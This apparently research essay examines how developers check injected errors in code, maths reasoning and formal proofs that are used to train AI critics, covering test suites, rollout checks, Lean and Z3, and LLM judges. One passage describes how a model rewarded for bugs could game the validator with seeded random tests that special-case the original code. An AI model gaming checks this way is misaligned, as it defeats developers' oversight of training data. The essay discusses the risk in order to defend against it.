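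Qi and colleagues then removed the tests, gave other agents each bug's type and location, and asked them to write their own witnesses. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, succeeded in 68.9% of cases within three attempts. A validator that relied on this agent's witnesses would have rejected about three in ten of these bugs, all of which were demonstrably real. Newer models probably do better.

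A good witness test written by a model can expose a bug that an ordinary test suite would almost never find. *StaAgent* (Nnorom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests static analysers, which are programs that look for bugs in code without running it. A model writes a small Java program containing a known kind of bug, then a test meant to trigger it. After the test fails, a model reads the record of the run and judges whether the failure matches the bug's description.

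One of these programs takes the absolute value of a text's hash code, a 32-bit whole number calculated from the text. This works unless the hash code is −2,147,483,648. The absolute value of that number is one more than the largest positive number that fits in 32 bits, so the result stays negative. The model's test used the text "polygenelubricants", which has that hash code, and checked that the result was not negative. Randomly chosen texts would trigger the bug about once in four billion tries.

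A test written by the model that made the bug is weaker evidence than a test that already existed, because the model may have misunderstood the task when writing both the bug and the test. StaAgent writes its buggy programs from scratch, so they have no correct version to compare with. An injected error does have one, and the developer can require the new test to pass on it. This removes tests that are wrong about behaviour the edit didn't change. But a model that has seen both versions can write a test that distinguishes them whenever a test can observe any difference in their behaviour. For the Java list, the test need only check that the capacity is 64. Such a test proves that the edit is not an equivalent mutant, but not that it is an error. It would be better to have another model write the test from the task description, without seeing the edit.

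*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* describes how a model could exploit these checks if training rewarded it for bugs that are repaired only some of the time. The model could write a test that passes or fails at random. If the developers required consistent results, the test could derive its random number from the text of the code, so that the same code always got the same result. If they also required the original code to pass, the model could add a special case for it. The test would then satisfy the pass-to-fail rule without checking anything the program does.

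The paper presents this as a theoretical possibility. Its first check blocks the most direct way to cheat by requiring that the test files come from the original project. But the model still writes the script and the parser, and could use either to cheat in a similar way. In SWE-smith, a person wrote the parser, which took about a minute per project.

### Flaky tests and trivial crashes

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, perhaps because it depends on a network connection or timing. If it happens to pass before a harmless edit and fail afterwards, the pass-to-fail rule misclassifies the edit as a bug.

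Even a few flaky tests matter. Suppose a suite has five, each of which fails 2% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a given one passes on the original and then fails on the edited code is 0.98 × 0.02, or 1.96%. The chance that at least one of the five does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0196)⁵ ≈ 9.4%.

The rule would therefore accept more than nine in 100 harmless edits. Requiring the same test to fail on three runs of the edited code would reduce this to about one in 25,000. But flaky failures are often not independent, since a network that is down for one run may still be down for the next. It helps to spread the runs out and alternate between the original and the edited code.

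Self-play SWE-RL instructs its model to leave out tests that fail on the original code. Wolf and colleagues excluded three projects for problems such as unreliable network access, very long test runs or failed builds. They then ran each remaining test suite once on the original code and allowed at most one failure. A single run will find a test that always fails, but it will usually miss one that fails one time in fifty.

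An edit that leaves out a bracket may make every test fail, so it satisfies the rule and is correctly labelled "wrong". But a critic learns little from it, because a compiler would have reported the fault anyway. For this reason, Yang and colleagues told the model not to write bugs that cause syntax or compilation errors, and Wolf and colleagues required that the test suite still run.

Some trivial crashes get past these precautions. In Python, a misspelt import crashes every test that loads the file, while the rest of the suite runs normally. Rejecting all crashes would also discard subtle errors, such as the price loop that runs past the end of its list. A reasonable compromise is to reject only faults that a compiler or a standard code checker would report without running the program.

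### What carries over to critics

SWE-smith, BugPilot and Self-play SWE-RL train agents that repair code, and Wolf and colleagues generate tasks for such agents. None of these systems was built to train critics. For a repair agent, the tests both confirm the bug and determine whether the repair worked, so the description of the bug is only a hint. Self-play SWE-RL leaves it out, on the grounds that the quality of free-form text is hard to evaluate automatically.

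Yang and colleagues compared models trained on repairs that started from generated bug reports with models trained on repairs that started from the original human reports. The former resolved 7.7% of the benchmark's issues and the latter 7.8%. Generated reports are evidently good enough to start a repair, but this doesn't show that they identify the cause correctly, because an agent can work from a poor report by running the code. A critic is trained to write the description or is scored against it, so a mistake in the description directly affects its training.

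The standard for the original code is also too loose for a critic. Yang and colleagues accepted a project if more than 80% of its tests passed. That is harmless in repair training, where only the tests that the edit broke have to go from failing to passing. But some of the tests that were already failing may fail because of real faults, and a critic that reported one would contradict the code's label.

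The proof that the changed code is wrong does carry over, and so does the witness. A developer can put the witness in the label, for example "given the marks 40 and 60, the function returns 100 instead of 50." A program can check that statement, unlike most explanations. The developer can also ask the critic for an input on which the code fails and run both versions on it. If the results differ, the critic has found a real effect of the edit, even if its wording doesn't match the label. A critic that can run code should not see the failing tests, because it could use them to find the bug without reading the code.

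The bugs that best train a repair agent may not be the best for training a critic. In Self-play SWE-RL, simply asking the model for a bug tended to produce one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and these trained the repair agent worst. Deleting large pieces of code worked better, and mixing deletions with reversals of past changes worked best. But a deletion, unlike a one-line change, leaves no faulty line for a critic's label to point to.

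## Checking corrupted reasoning by its final answer

Maths problems often have a known answer, so the simplest way to check a corrupted solution is to compare its final answer with the known one. The developer keeps the solution as an example of faulty work if the answers differ and discards it if they match.

If the known answer is right, a corrupted solution that reaches a different answer must contain an error somewhere. But the check can also reject genuine errors. Suppose the problem is whether 12 × 15 is even or odd. The original solution calculates that 12 × 15 = 180 and concludes that the product is even. An edit changes 180 to 170, which is also even. The final answer is still right, so the check discards the edit, even though 12 × 15 = 170 is false.

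The check can also confirm a false label, because a wrong answer doesn't show which step contains the error. Suppose 12 tickets cost £15 each with £20 off the total, so the right answer is £160. A model that is supposed to corrupt the multiplication only reorders it as 15 × 12 = 180, then subtracts incorrectly and gets £140. Because the answer is wrong, the check accepts a label that places the error in the multiplication instead of the subtraction.

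Right answers with wrong steps are common on hard problems. ProcessBench is a benchmark of 3,400 model-written solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that 7 of its 400 solutions to grade-school problems reach the right answer despite a wrong step, compared with 259 of its 1,000 solutions to problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. ProcessBench isn't a random sample of solutions, but the researchers saw the same trend when they read right-answer solutions by one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which they work on. A developer who selects original solutions by their final answers will therefore start with some that are already faulty.

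The comparison also requires the rest of the solution to follow from the edited step. If the edit changes only one line, the old answer is still at the end, and a model that sees it will probably repeat it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that when corrupted reasoning ended in a correct answer line, a model with 3 billion parameters gave the right answer 95% of the time, and one with 8 billion did so 98.7% of the time. A developer should therefore delete everything after the edited step and have a model finish the solution from there.

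### Finishing the solution from both versions

*SPC* starts from a solution that a solver model got right. Its sneaky generator rewrites one randomly chosen step to introduce one of five types of error, such as a miscalculation or a misread condition. The pair of steps passes the check only if at least 75% of rollouts (completions) from the original step reach the correct answer and none from the rewritten step do.

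This largely solves the problem of the slip in the subtraction, because the solver is about as likely to make such a slip after either version of the step. Slips alone will therefore rarely produce a large difference between the two. An earlier mistake that makes the answer wrong would do so for both versions.

However, the check measures whether a step leads the solver to the right answer, not whether the step is true. A true step that starts the solver on a hopeless approach could reduce its success rate to zero. One of the five error types is "incorrect approach", so some accepted steps may be unhelpful rather than false, and it would be wrong to label those as mathematical errors.

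Most rewritten steps failed the check. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the solver, 21.5% passed at first and 33.6% passed after two rounds of training the generator. Training penalised the generator for steps that failed, and without this penalty the pass rate fell to 12.1%. The rejected steps presumably include harmless edits and genuine errors that the solver recovered from. The choice of problems also matters, because a solver that finds a problem difficult is probably less able to recover from a mistake. About 90% of the training data came from problems that the solver got right in only one or two of four attempts.

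The critic improved over the same two rounds. The average of its accuracy on correct and on wrong steps rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench. It rose from 71.0% to 75.8% on PRM800K, a collection of solution steps that people labelled for OpenAI. On DeltaBench, which contains longer reasoning, it rose from 54.9% to 60.5%.

These gains don't show how much the rollout check contributed, because the researchers did not train a critic on unchecked errors for comparison. Other choices clearly affected the score. In the second round, training on data from a badly unbalanced contest between generator and critic gave a ProcessBench score of 72.0%, while data from a more even contest gave 77.7%.

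### How many rollouts are enough

Suppose that after an edit each rollout has a probability *p* of reaching the right answer, independently of the others. The probability that *N* rollouts all fail is

(1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is 30%, eight rollouts all fail with probability 0.7⁸, or about 6%. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

| Chance of success after the edit | 4 rollouts all fail | 8 all fail | 16 all fail | 32 all fail |
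|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 30% | 24% | 6% | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| 75% | 0.4% | 0.002% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

The meaning of the 6% depends on why the solver succeeds 30% of the time. If the edit is harmless and the problem is hard, a developer who looks only at the edited version has a 6% chance of accepting a false label. If the edit is a genuine error that the solver repairs 30% of the time, the developer has a 94% chance of discarding a good example. Running more rollouts therefore reduces the number of false labels accepted but increases the number of genuine errors discarded.

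Requiring the original step to succeed at least 75% of the time gives much better protection against harmless edits. If an edit makes no difference to the solver, the pair passes only if the solver happens to reach 75% from the original step and fail every time from the edited one. With eight rollouts from each, the chance of this is always less than 0.1%, and is highest when the solver's success rate *p* is a little under 40%. With four from each, it can reach 2.3%. *SPC* doesn't say how many rollouts it used.

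A developer who can run more rollouts would do better to relax the requirement that every rollout from the edited step fail. Suppose the developer runs 32 from each version and keeps the pair if at least 24 succeed from the original step and at most 8 from the edited one. An edit that makes no difference would have a less than 1 in 80,000 chance of passing. A genuine error that cuts the solver's success rate from 90% to 10% would pass 99% of the time, but only 3% of the time if all 32 rollouts from the edited step had to fail.

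Problems with few possible answers make this check even less reliable. If an error ruins the solver's reasoning on a yes-or-no question and it guesses, it will still be right half the time, and all eight rollouts will fail only 0.4% of the time. Guessing can also work on problems with numerical answers. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) found that the 20 most common answers made up 53% of the answers in its pool of olympiad problems, so it limited how many problems could have the same answer.

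### When the solver repairs the error

Reasoning models often recover from a mistake placed in the long working they write before answering. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 and inserted them into the reasoning of four open models. Qwen3-4B detected and corrected the error in 42.7% of grade-school problems and 81.9% of harder ones.

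Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 openly corrected the error less than 6% of the time on the grade-school problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, they carried it through to a wrong conclusion in their working but then gave the right final answer. In one example, the working ended at $20, but the model gave the correct answer, $18. The effect persisted on new problems that the models could not have memorised. It also persisted when the researchers hid the question, so the models weren't solving the problem again.

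If a solver has a 60% chance of recovering from an error on a given problem, all eight rollouts will fail less than once in 1,000 times. The rollout check would therefore discard almost every such error, even one as clear as 3 + 4 = 6.

von Recum and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They took 600 maths problems that nine reasoning models had all solved, cut each model's reasoning short at five different points, added a wrong step written by another model, and sampled eight continuations. In most settings, nearly all the problems still had at least five right answers out of eight. Larger models recovered more often, and early errors did more damage.

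Part of this recovery may be only apparent, because the paper's own example of a wrong step is correct. The problem concerns a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when you put a 5 in front of it. The supposedly wrong step states that the new number is 500 plus the original, and that this is 12 less than nine times the original, which follows directly from the problem (the number is 64). If many of the inserted steps were also correct, the models often had no error to recover from. But the models also generally recovered from invented mathematical facts, and the paper's example of one of those is false.

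Early errors can be harder to recover from. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) slightly altered a model's correct conclusion and gave it back to the model as the first step of its reasoning, and accuracy dropped substantially. A rollout check is therefore likely to keep more early errors than late ones, and a critic trained on the errors it keeps would see few of the local slips that a good solver corrects.

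A weaker solver repairs fewer errors, but it also causes more sound steps to be marked as wrong. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used eight rollouts per step to look for the first error in ProcessBench solutions and compared the results with the human labels. When the solver could rarely solve a problem, it often failed even from sound steps, so the rollouts placed the error too early. A more capable solver tended to place errors too late, especially on problems it usually solved, because it could work round the first mistake and failed only after several had built up.

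Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, also found that larger solvers did not reliably produce more accurate labels. They compared labels from seven solvers with human labels on PRM800K, counting a step as correct if any of eight rollouts succeeded. Accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%, and the largest solver (32 billion parameters) was less accurate than the smallest (1.5 billion).

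They then had a language model read the successful rollouts and discount any that explicitly corrected the step in question. This raised accuracy to between 66.7% and 71.0%, depending on the solver and the judge. It can't detect the silent repairs that Phan and colleagues found, because those leave no written correction. A formal check of the step itself would not depend on the solver's skill.

### Locating the first wrong step

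*SPC* only has to test a step that it has deliberately changed. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, labelled natural mistakes, so they also had to find them. They collected solutions with wrong answers, cut each one off after every step in turn, and had a solver finish it several times. They labelled a step as the first error if

- every rollout from that step and from every later step failed, and
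- more than half the rollouts from each earlier step succeeded.

If no step met both conditions, they discarded the solution. Suppose a solution has five steps, with eight rollouts from each:

| Successes after steps 1 to 5 | Result |
|---|---|
| 8, 7, 6, 0, 0 | Step 4 is the first error |
| 8, 7, 2, 0, 0 | Discard, because step 3 is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong |
| 8, 7, 0, 1, 0 | Discard, because the solver recovered once after step 4 |

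They applied an equally strict test to solutions with right answers, labelling one as correct only if more than half the rollouts from each intermediate step succeeded. This removes some solutions that reach the right answer by a faulty route.

This rule would give a developer who injects errors more information than comparing the original and edited versions of one step. If success has already collapsed before the edited step, the original solution probably had an error of its own. But the rule needs more rollouts. At eight per step, a ten-step solution takes 80, while comparing two versions of one step takes only 16. The rule can still place the error too late. If the solver usually repairs a false third step but never a false fourth one, the rule will mark the fourth as the error.

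*DeepCritic* also gives some idea of how useful the labels are. The critic's average F1 score was 54.1 before reinforcement learning. It rose to 63.5 after training on 14,200 solutions labelled by rollouts, and to 67.1 after training on 40,700 labelled by people. Rollouts gave most of the benefit of human labels. However, the human-labelled set was almost three times as large and used different problems, so the remaining gap may not be due to label quality.

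### Rollouts, judges and people

Zhang and colleagues compared labelling methods more directly by training process reward models, which score each step of a solution but don't explain what is wrong with it. One model was trained on 860,000 solutions labelled by rollouts. Another was trained on the same solutions labelled by a judge, the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which classified each step as correct or incorrect. A third was trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples from PRM800K. The table gives their F1 scores on ProcessBench, which combine accuracy at finding the first error in faulty solutions with accuracy at recognising correct solutions.

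| Source of the labels | Grade-school problems | Omni-MATH | Average of all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Rollout labels were the best of the three on easy problems and by far the worst on hard ones. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on them found the first error in only 12.1% of faulty solutions and wrongly flagged errors in almost half of the correct ones. This is probably because the solver often failed to reach the right answer from sound steps on hard problems, so the model learned to flag such steps as errors.

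The ranking was reversed when the researchers used each model to choose the best of eight solutions and counted how often the chosen answer was right. The rollout-trained model averaged 65.9%, the judge-trained one 65.3% and the human-trained one 64.9%. This makes sense, because rollouts measure the chance of reaching the right answer. But a developer who evaluated a critic this way could conclude that rollout labels were the best, when they were the worst for finding errors.

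The researchers also varied how many of the eight rollouts had to succeed for a step to count as correct. Requiring one success worked best, and results got worse as the number rose. So when rollouts are the only evidence, it is better to call a step wrong only if they all fail, even though this lets some errors that a rollout later repairs pass as correct.

Their main remedy was consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agree on where the first error is. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions survived. A model trained on these found errors much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. In this experiment, filtering by agreement reduced the amount of training data needed but didn't clearly improve on using the judge alone.

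At a larger scale, filtering reduced 3 million examples to 1.5 million. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the much larger judge that had helped to label its training data. A final-answer check misses solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. On the 259 Omni-MATH solutions of this kind, the model found the error 56.0% of the time, compared with 28.2% for a model trained on human labels and 1.2% for one trained on an older set of rollout labels. Some of this improvement probably comes from having more data. Another way to improve is to use training methods that allow for noisy rollout labels.

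The filter favours errors that are easy for the judge to detect and that the solver cannot repair. When the judge detects an error that the solver can repair, the two disagree and the example is discarded. The filter also keeps examples on which the judge and the solver make the same mistake. Both were Qwen2.5 models in this study, so they may well have shared some mistakes.

A developer who injects errors can also use the position of the edit as evidence. If the rollouts and the judge both place the error at the edited step, the label's location is probably right. If both place it at an earlier step, the original reasoning was probably already faulty, and the developer can correct the label instead of discarding the example.

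## Checking steps with logic solvers and proof assistants

Unlike rollouts, a formal check tests the edited step itself. Someone first has to write the step in a formal language, where every symbol has an exact meaning. A program can then test whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

A logic solver such as Z3 takes a set of formulas and searches for values of the variables that make them all true. To test a step, a developer gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If no such values exist, the conclusion can't be false while the premises are true, so the step follows. If the solver finds such values, they are a counterexample and can serve as the witness in a label.

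A proof assistant such as Isabelle or Lean checks a proof that a person or a model has written. If it accepts the proof, the conclusion follows, but a rejection doesn't show that the conclusion is false, because another proof might succeed. Showing that a step is false requires a proof of its negation.

| Result for the edited step | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The solver rules out every counterexample, or the assistant accepts a proof | The step follows |
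| The solver finds a counterexample, or the assistant accepts a proof of the negation | The step does not follow, so the edit is a genuine error if the original step did |
| The solver gives up, or nobody finds a proof either way | Undecided |

Some steps will always remain undecided, for the same reason that no algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant. Counting undecided steps as errors would create false labels, so a developer should discard them.

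### One changed premise

Suppose a solution concludes that a match is off, from four premises:

1. If it rained, the pitch is wet (R → W).
2. If the pitch is wet, the match is off (W → M).
3. It rained (R).
4. If the match is off, the café is closed (M → C).

The solver looks for an assignment that makes all four premises true and M false. Premise 3 makes R true, premise 1 then makes W true, and premise 2 makes M true. No such assignment exists, so the conclusion follows.

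Now an edit reverses premise 2 to "if the match is off, the pitch is wet" (M → W). The solver finds an assignment where R and W are true and M and C are false, so it rained, the pitch is wet, and the match goes ahead. All four premises hold, including 2 and 4, which apply only when the match is off. The conclusion is false under this assignment, so it no longer follows from the premises.

If the edit instead changes premise 4 to "if the match is off, the café is open", the conclusion still follows, because it depends only on the first three premises. Labelling the argument invalid would therefore be wrong. The edit could still be another kind of error. If the task states the premises and the solution misquotes the fourth, a critic can rightly report the misquotation.

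### Training step checkers on formal labels

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses both logic solvers and proof assistants to label training data for process reward models. Its method, FoVer, labels mistakes that models make naturally, but it could check injected errors in the same way. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote formal solutions to logic puzzles, and Qwen also wrote Isabelle proofs of answers to school-level word problems. The dataset has 20,000 steps of each type, half of them wrong.

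Each step in a logic puzzle cites some premises and states a conclusion. FoVer turns each step into a separate claim that the cited premises imply the conclusion, and Z3 tests that claim. The test assumes earlier results are correct, so one mistake doesn't make every later step wrong.

Isabelle normally stops at the first error, so the researchers used its keyword "sorry", which makes it accept a claim without proof. They first put "sorry" in every step and discarded any proof that still produced an error, because that error had to be one of form. They then tested each step of the remaining proofs by running the proof with "sorry" in every other step. This took about three seconds per step, and Z3 labelled all the logic puzzles in under ten minutes.

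The labels are accurate, but a step labelled as an error can still have a conclusion that follows from the facts. In one of the dataset's examples, the goal is to prove "not B". The solution cites fact 6, which is about a different proposition, and Z3 correctly rejects the step. But fact 14 is "not A and not B", so "not B" does follow from the facts. A critic trained to explain that the conclusion is unsupported would learn something false, because the fault is in the citation. An Isabelle rejection is even weaker evidence that a statement is false, because it shows only that the proof command in that step failed.

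Checking each step separately can also miss an error. A solution could assume what it is meant to prove and then conclude it, and each step would follow from the one before. Kamoi and colleagues left out puzzles whose solutions use temporary assumptions, and they suggest adding a check of the whole proof to handle them.

Training on these labels helped with ordinary prose. On the maths solutions in ProcessBench, Llama scored a correct step above a wrong one 77.3% of the time, up from 67.4%, and Qwen did so 85.8% of the time, up from 75.9%. Each model also chose the best of seven solutions to tasks quite unlike the training data. The table gives the percentage of chosen solutions that were right.

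| Task | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Knowledge questions without maths | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
| Schedules, shuffled objects and word sorting | 74.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 |

Llama accounted for most of the improvement. The newer Qwen 3 4B's average over five benchmarks rose only from 86.5% to 87.2%. The baseline models also had no training in scoring steps, so some of the gain may come from practice at the task. Isolating the value of accurate labels would require training the same model on the same steps with noisier labels, which the researchers didn't do.

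Formal training may also make a checker too strict. One solution rounded 5.444… to 5.44 in an intermediate step, which made no difference to the answer. The Llama model scored that step 1.00 before training and 0.68 after.

### A theoretical bound that says little

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to explain mathematically why FoVer's training carries over to prose. They give a PAC-Bayesian bound, a limit that holds with high probability on the average error of models drawn from a distribution that may depend on the training data. In simplified form, it is

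error on new tasks ≤ training error + Δ + *D* + 2*DL* + *S*.

Δ is the share of wrong labels, *D* measures how much the new tasks differ from the training tasks, *L* limits how sharply the model's score can change between similar steps, and *S* collects terms that shrink as the training set grows.

The analysis assumes that the training steps are independent samples, although steps from the same solution aren't. It also assumes that the labeller is smooth, meaning that similar steps get similar labels. The smoothness assumption fits injected errors poorly, because changing one sign can turn a true step into a false one.

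The bigger problem is *D*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources of steps give to any set of steps. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never overlap. FoVer's training steps are logical formulas and Isabelle code, while the test steps are mostly English. A simple program could tell them apart almost every time, so *D* must be close to 1. The bound on the error rate is then about 100%, which any model satisfies.

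Rahman and Alsharari instead use values of *D* between 0.05 and 0.30, without explaining how they measured them. Their results also contradict the formula. None of its terms can be negative, so the bound must be at least 0.30 when *D* is 0.30, but they report 0.252. For *D* = 0.05, they report both an accuracy of 78.6% and an error of 0.082. I wouldn't use these figures to predict how a formally trained critic will do on prose. The argument does support the modest claim that wrong labels can change a model's measured error by at most Δ.

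### Taking labels from Lean's first error

*Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) took step labels from Lean's error messages, labelling every step before the first error "correct" and the rest "incorrect". A checker trained on these labels was slightly better at choosing an output that Lean would accept than a checker trained only on whether Lean accepted the whole output. On a random set of library theorems, it succeeded 30.3% of the time, against 27.3% for the other checker.

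*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses a similar rule, in which one failed step invalidates all later steps. This is reasonable when the goal is a complete proof. But a later step may still be true, so a developer training a critic should treat only the first "incorrect" label as a judgement of the step itself.

Even the first error may have nothing to do with mathematics, because a model may get Lean's syntax wrong or use a theorem name from an older version of Lean's library. When Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, between 1% and 6% of its outputs compiled, depending on the test set. This probably reflects its knowledge of Lean more than its mathematical ability. *CriticLean* (2025) analysed 2,000 faulty translations into Lean and found that type and syntax errors were the most common.

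Correct proofs can also fail to compile. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) began with 56,090 proofs from public collections to build APRIL, a dataset of broken Lean proofs. Only 39,492 of them compiled in their version of Lean. Version changes and missing context probably explain many of the failures.

*LeanPRM* tries to separate mathematical errors from mere syntax errors. A Claude model writes each step of a proof in both prose and Lean, without seeing Lean's response. Lean finds the first step that fails, and a second model call classifies the error. If only the syntax is wrong, the second call may try once to repair it.

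To check the labels, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 read a sample of the proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but it found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Many of those 20 had failed for reasons specific to Lean, such as using an automatic command on something it could not prove. Claude considered 77% to 93% of the steps with these types of failure sound, so the researchers removed every step in those categories.

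That only partly solved the problem. In each of the two largest remaining categories, the judge still rated 13 of 30 supposedly wrong steps as sound. If those ratings were correct, false labels in these two categories alone would make up about a fifth of all remaining "incorrect" labels. The true figure may be lower because a judge can miss errors.

Training on the labels still improved a model with 4 billion parameters from 37.1% to 72.8% on Hard2Verify, the benchmark of olympiad-level solutions. The same model trained on the human labels of PRM800K reached 63.1%. On ProcessBench, the model did better with the human labels, scoring 83.0 compared with 74.9 for the Lean labels. The researchers suspect, but haven't tested, that this is because their labels mark a true but unjustified step as an error, while ProcessBench does so only if the gap affects the solution.

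The first-error rule can also mislabel a correct step. One proof in LeanPRM's benchmark stops after "Let S denote the sum of all the a_i". The rule marks this step as incorrect because the proof is incomplete, although there is nothing wrong with defining S.

### Errors injected into formal proofs

If the original is itself a formal proof, its specification includes being accepted by Lean, so an edit that makes Lean reject it is a genuine error in that sense. APRIL contains 260,125 proofs broken in this way. Wang and colleagues made the edits by

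- replacing a theorem with a related one
- replacing a tactic (a command that carries out part of a proof) with a similar one
- blanking out one line, or everything after a certain point, and having a model fill the gap.

Some edits left the proof correct, so the researchers kept only those that stopped it from compiling. When they asked a model to introduce specific well-known mistakes, many of the edited proofs still compiled, and other edits changed unrelated parts of the proof. Discarding the proofs that compiled therefore removed many harmless edits, but a failure to compile, like a failing test, couldn't confirm the type of mistake.

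The tactic swaps, which make up about 24% of the dataset, can introduce a genuine error into a proof even though the claim being proved is still true. For example, `nlinarith` can prove that *ab* is positive when *a* and *b* are, because it can multiply the two assumptions together. Replacing it with the similar tactic `linarith`, which doesn't multiply them, makes the proof fail. It would be correct to label this error "this tactic can't prove the claim" but wrong to label it "the claim is false". With theorem swaps, Lean sometimes reports the failure far from the edit, so a developer who knows where the edit is should use that location instead.

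*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tests models as judges by pairing correct Lean proofs with wrong ones. For four of its five kinds of error, the wrong proof had to be readable as Lean code, fail Lean's check, and contain more than a superficial mistake. The fifth kind replaces the proof with Python code, which may calculate the right answer but isn't a Lean proof. Claude Opus 4.5, now an old model, did best of the models tested, scoring the correct proof higher in 70.1% of the 250 pairs. Lean distinguished correct proofs from wrong ones with certainty wherever the researchers used it.

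Compiling a formal statement cannot confirm an error in its meaning. *FormalRx* requires its altered statements to compile, so that a critic has to compare them with the original problem. Its instructions suggest changes such as dropping the condition that a number is positive, or replacing `Finset.range` with `Set.Ico`. The second change could easily leave the meaning intact, because both expressions can describe the same whole numbers. To confirm such an error, a developer would need a proof that the two statements differ in meaning.

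### When the translation is wrong

A checker certifies the formal statement, not the sentence it came from. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. It gives three Lean versions, all well formed:

- The first is faithful, and includes the condition that the set isn't empty.
- The second omits that condition, which makes it false.
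- The third says that for every point *y* there is a point *x* where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, because *x* can be *y*.

We would learn nothing about the theorem by refuting the second or proving the third. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of one system's translations changed the meaning in some way.

People make these mistakes too. *ReForm* (2025) reports errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written statements in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet, two widely used benchmarks. The count also depends on how strict the reader is. When *Fyan* (2026) rechecked 300 translations against a single criterion, it relabelled 56 from faithful to unfaithful and none the other way.

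FoVer largely avoids this problem because its models train on the formal text. If a developer attached the labels to the original word problems instead, some could be wrong, as one of FoVer's examples shows. In the problem, Jorge is 16 in 2005 and Simon is 24 years older, so Simon is 45 in 2010. The formal version calculates Simon's age in 2010 as 57 + (2010 − 2022 + 2005), which is more than 2,000. Isabelle accepts a step that repeats this formula because it follows from the formal assumptions.

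Injected errors are especially hard to translate because a model may correct them in the process. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) calls this silent correction. One edit changed 45 to 51 in a step that assumed 3^*x* = 5. Kimina, a translation model, correctly made *x* a real number when translating the original step, but made it a whole number when translating the edited one. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. A validator using this translation would reject a genuine error as harmless.

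Researchers tested eight translation systems on 12,784 reasoning steps and altered counterparts. All four systems trained specifically for translation often silently corrected errors, and those that best preserved correct steps were also the most likely to repair wrong ones. General-purpose models did this much less often. A developer who chooses a translator by its success on correct mathematics could therefore pick one that preserves errors poorly.

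The safest rule is to translate both versions of a step and accept the edit only if the original can be proved and the edited version can be refuted. This is similar to the pass-to-fail rule for code, but it doesn't guarantee that the translation is faithful. As Cornish and colleagues point out, a system that translated every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1 would pass.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), a model translates a sentence into logic, back into ordinary language, and into logic again, and a solver tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. On a separate measure, rules that failed this test changed in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as those that passed. The test would miss a misreading that recurs on each pass.

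A developer checking an injected error can also compare the formal versions of the original and edited steps, which should differ only where the sentences do. In Kimina's case, the sentences differed in one number, but the formal versions also differed in the type of *x*.

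## Using language models to judge inserted errors

A test suite can't detect a wrong conclusion in an astrophysics paper, and most of the paper's argument can't be translated into Lean. When developers inject errors into work like this, a program can check the form of an edit, but a reader has to judge whether the edit is wrong.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) injected 357 errors into 30 recent preprints. Their program accepted an edit if the old text occurred exactly once in the source, the new text differed from it, the citations stayed the same and the paper still compiled. An edit can meet all these conditions without being an error. One of their examples drops the word "Schechter-like" from a phrase about the parametric model that a cited paper introduced. The shorter phrase is less informative but still true. Another changes a count of galaxies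 from 47,279 to 47,269. The new number is false, but a reader can't detect a difference of ten from an abstract that gives the total as about 290,000.

To catch edits like these, developers use a judge, a language model that reads an injected error and decides whether it is genuine.

### Why judging is easier than criticising

A critic gets only the changed work and has to find the fault. A judge can also be given the original, the exact edit, the inserter's explanation and sometimes a reference answer, so it only has to compare two passages and assess one argument. In *FLAWS*, the benchmark of errors in scientific papers, GPT-5 found only 31% of the errors it had inserted itself, even with ten guesses per paper. The benchmark kept only errors that the model had missed on an earlier attempt, which would lower that figure, but finding the errors is still clearly hard.

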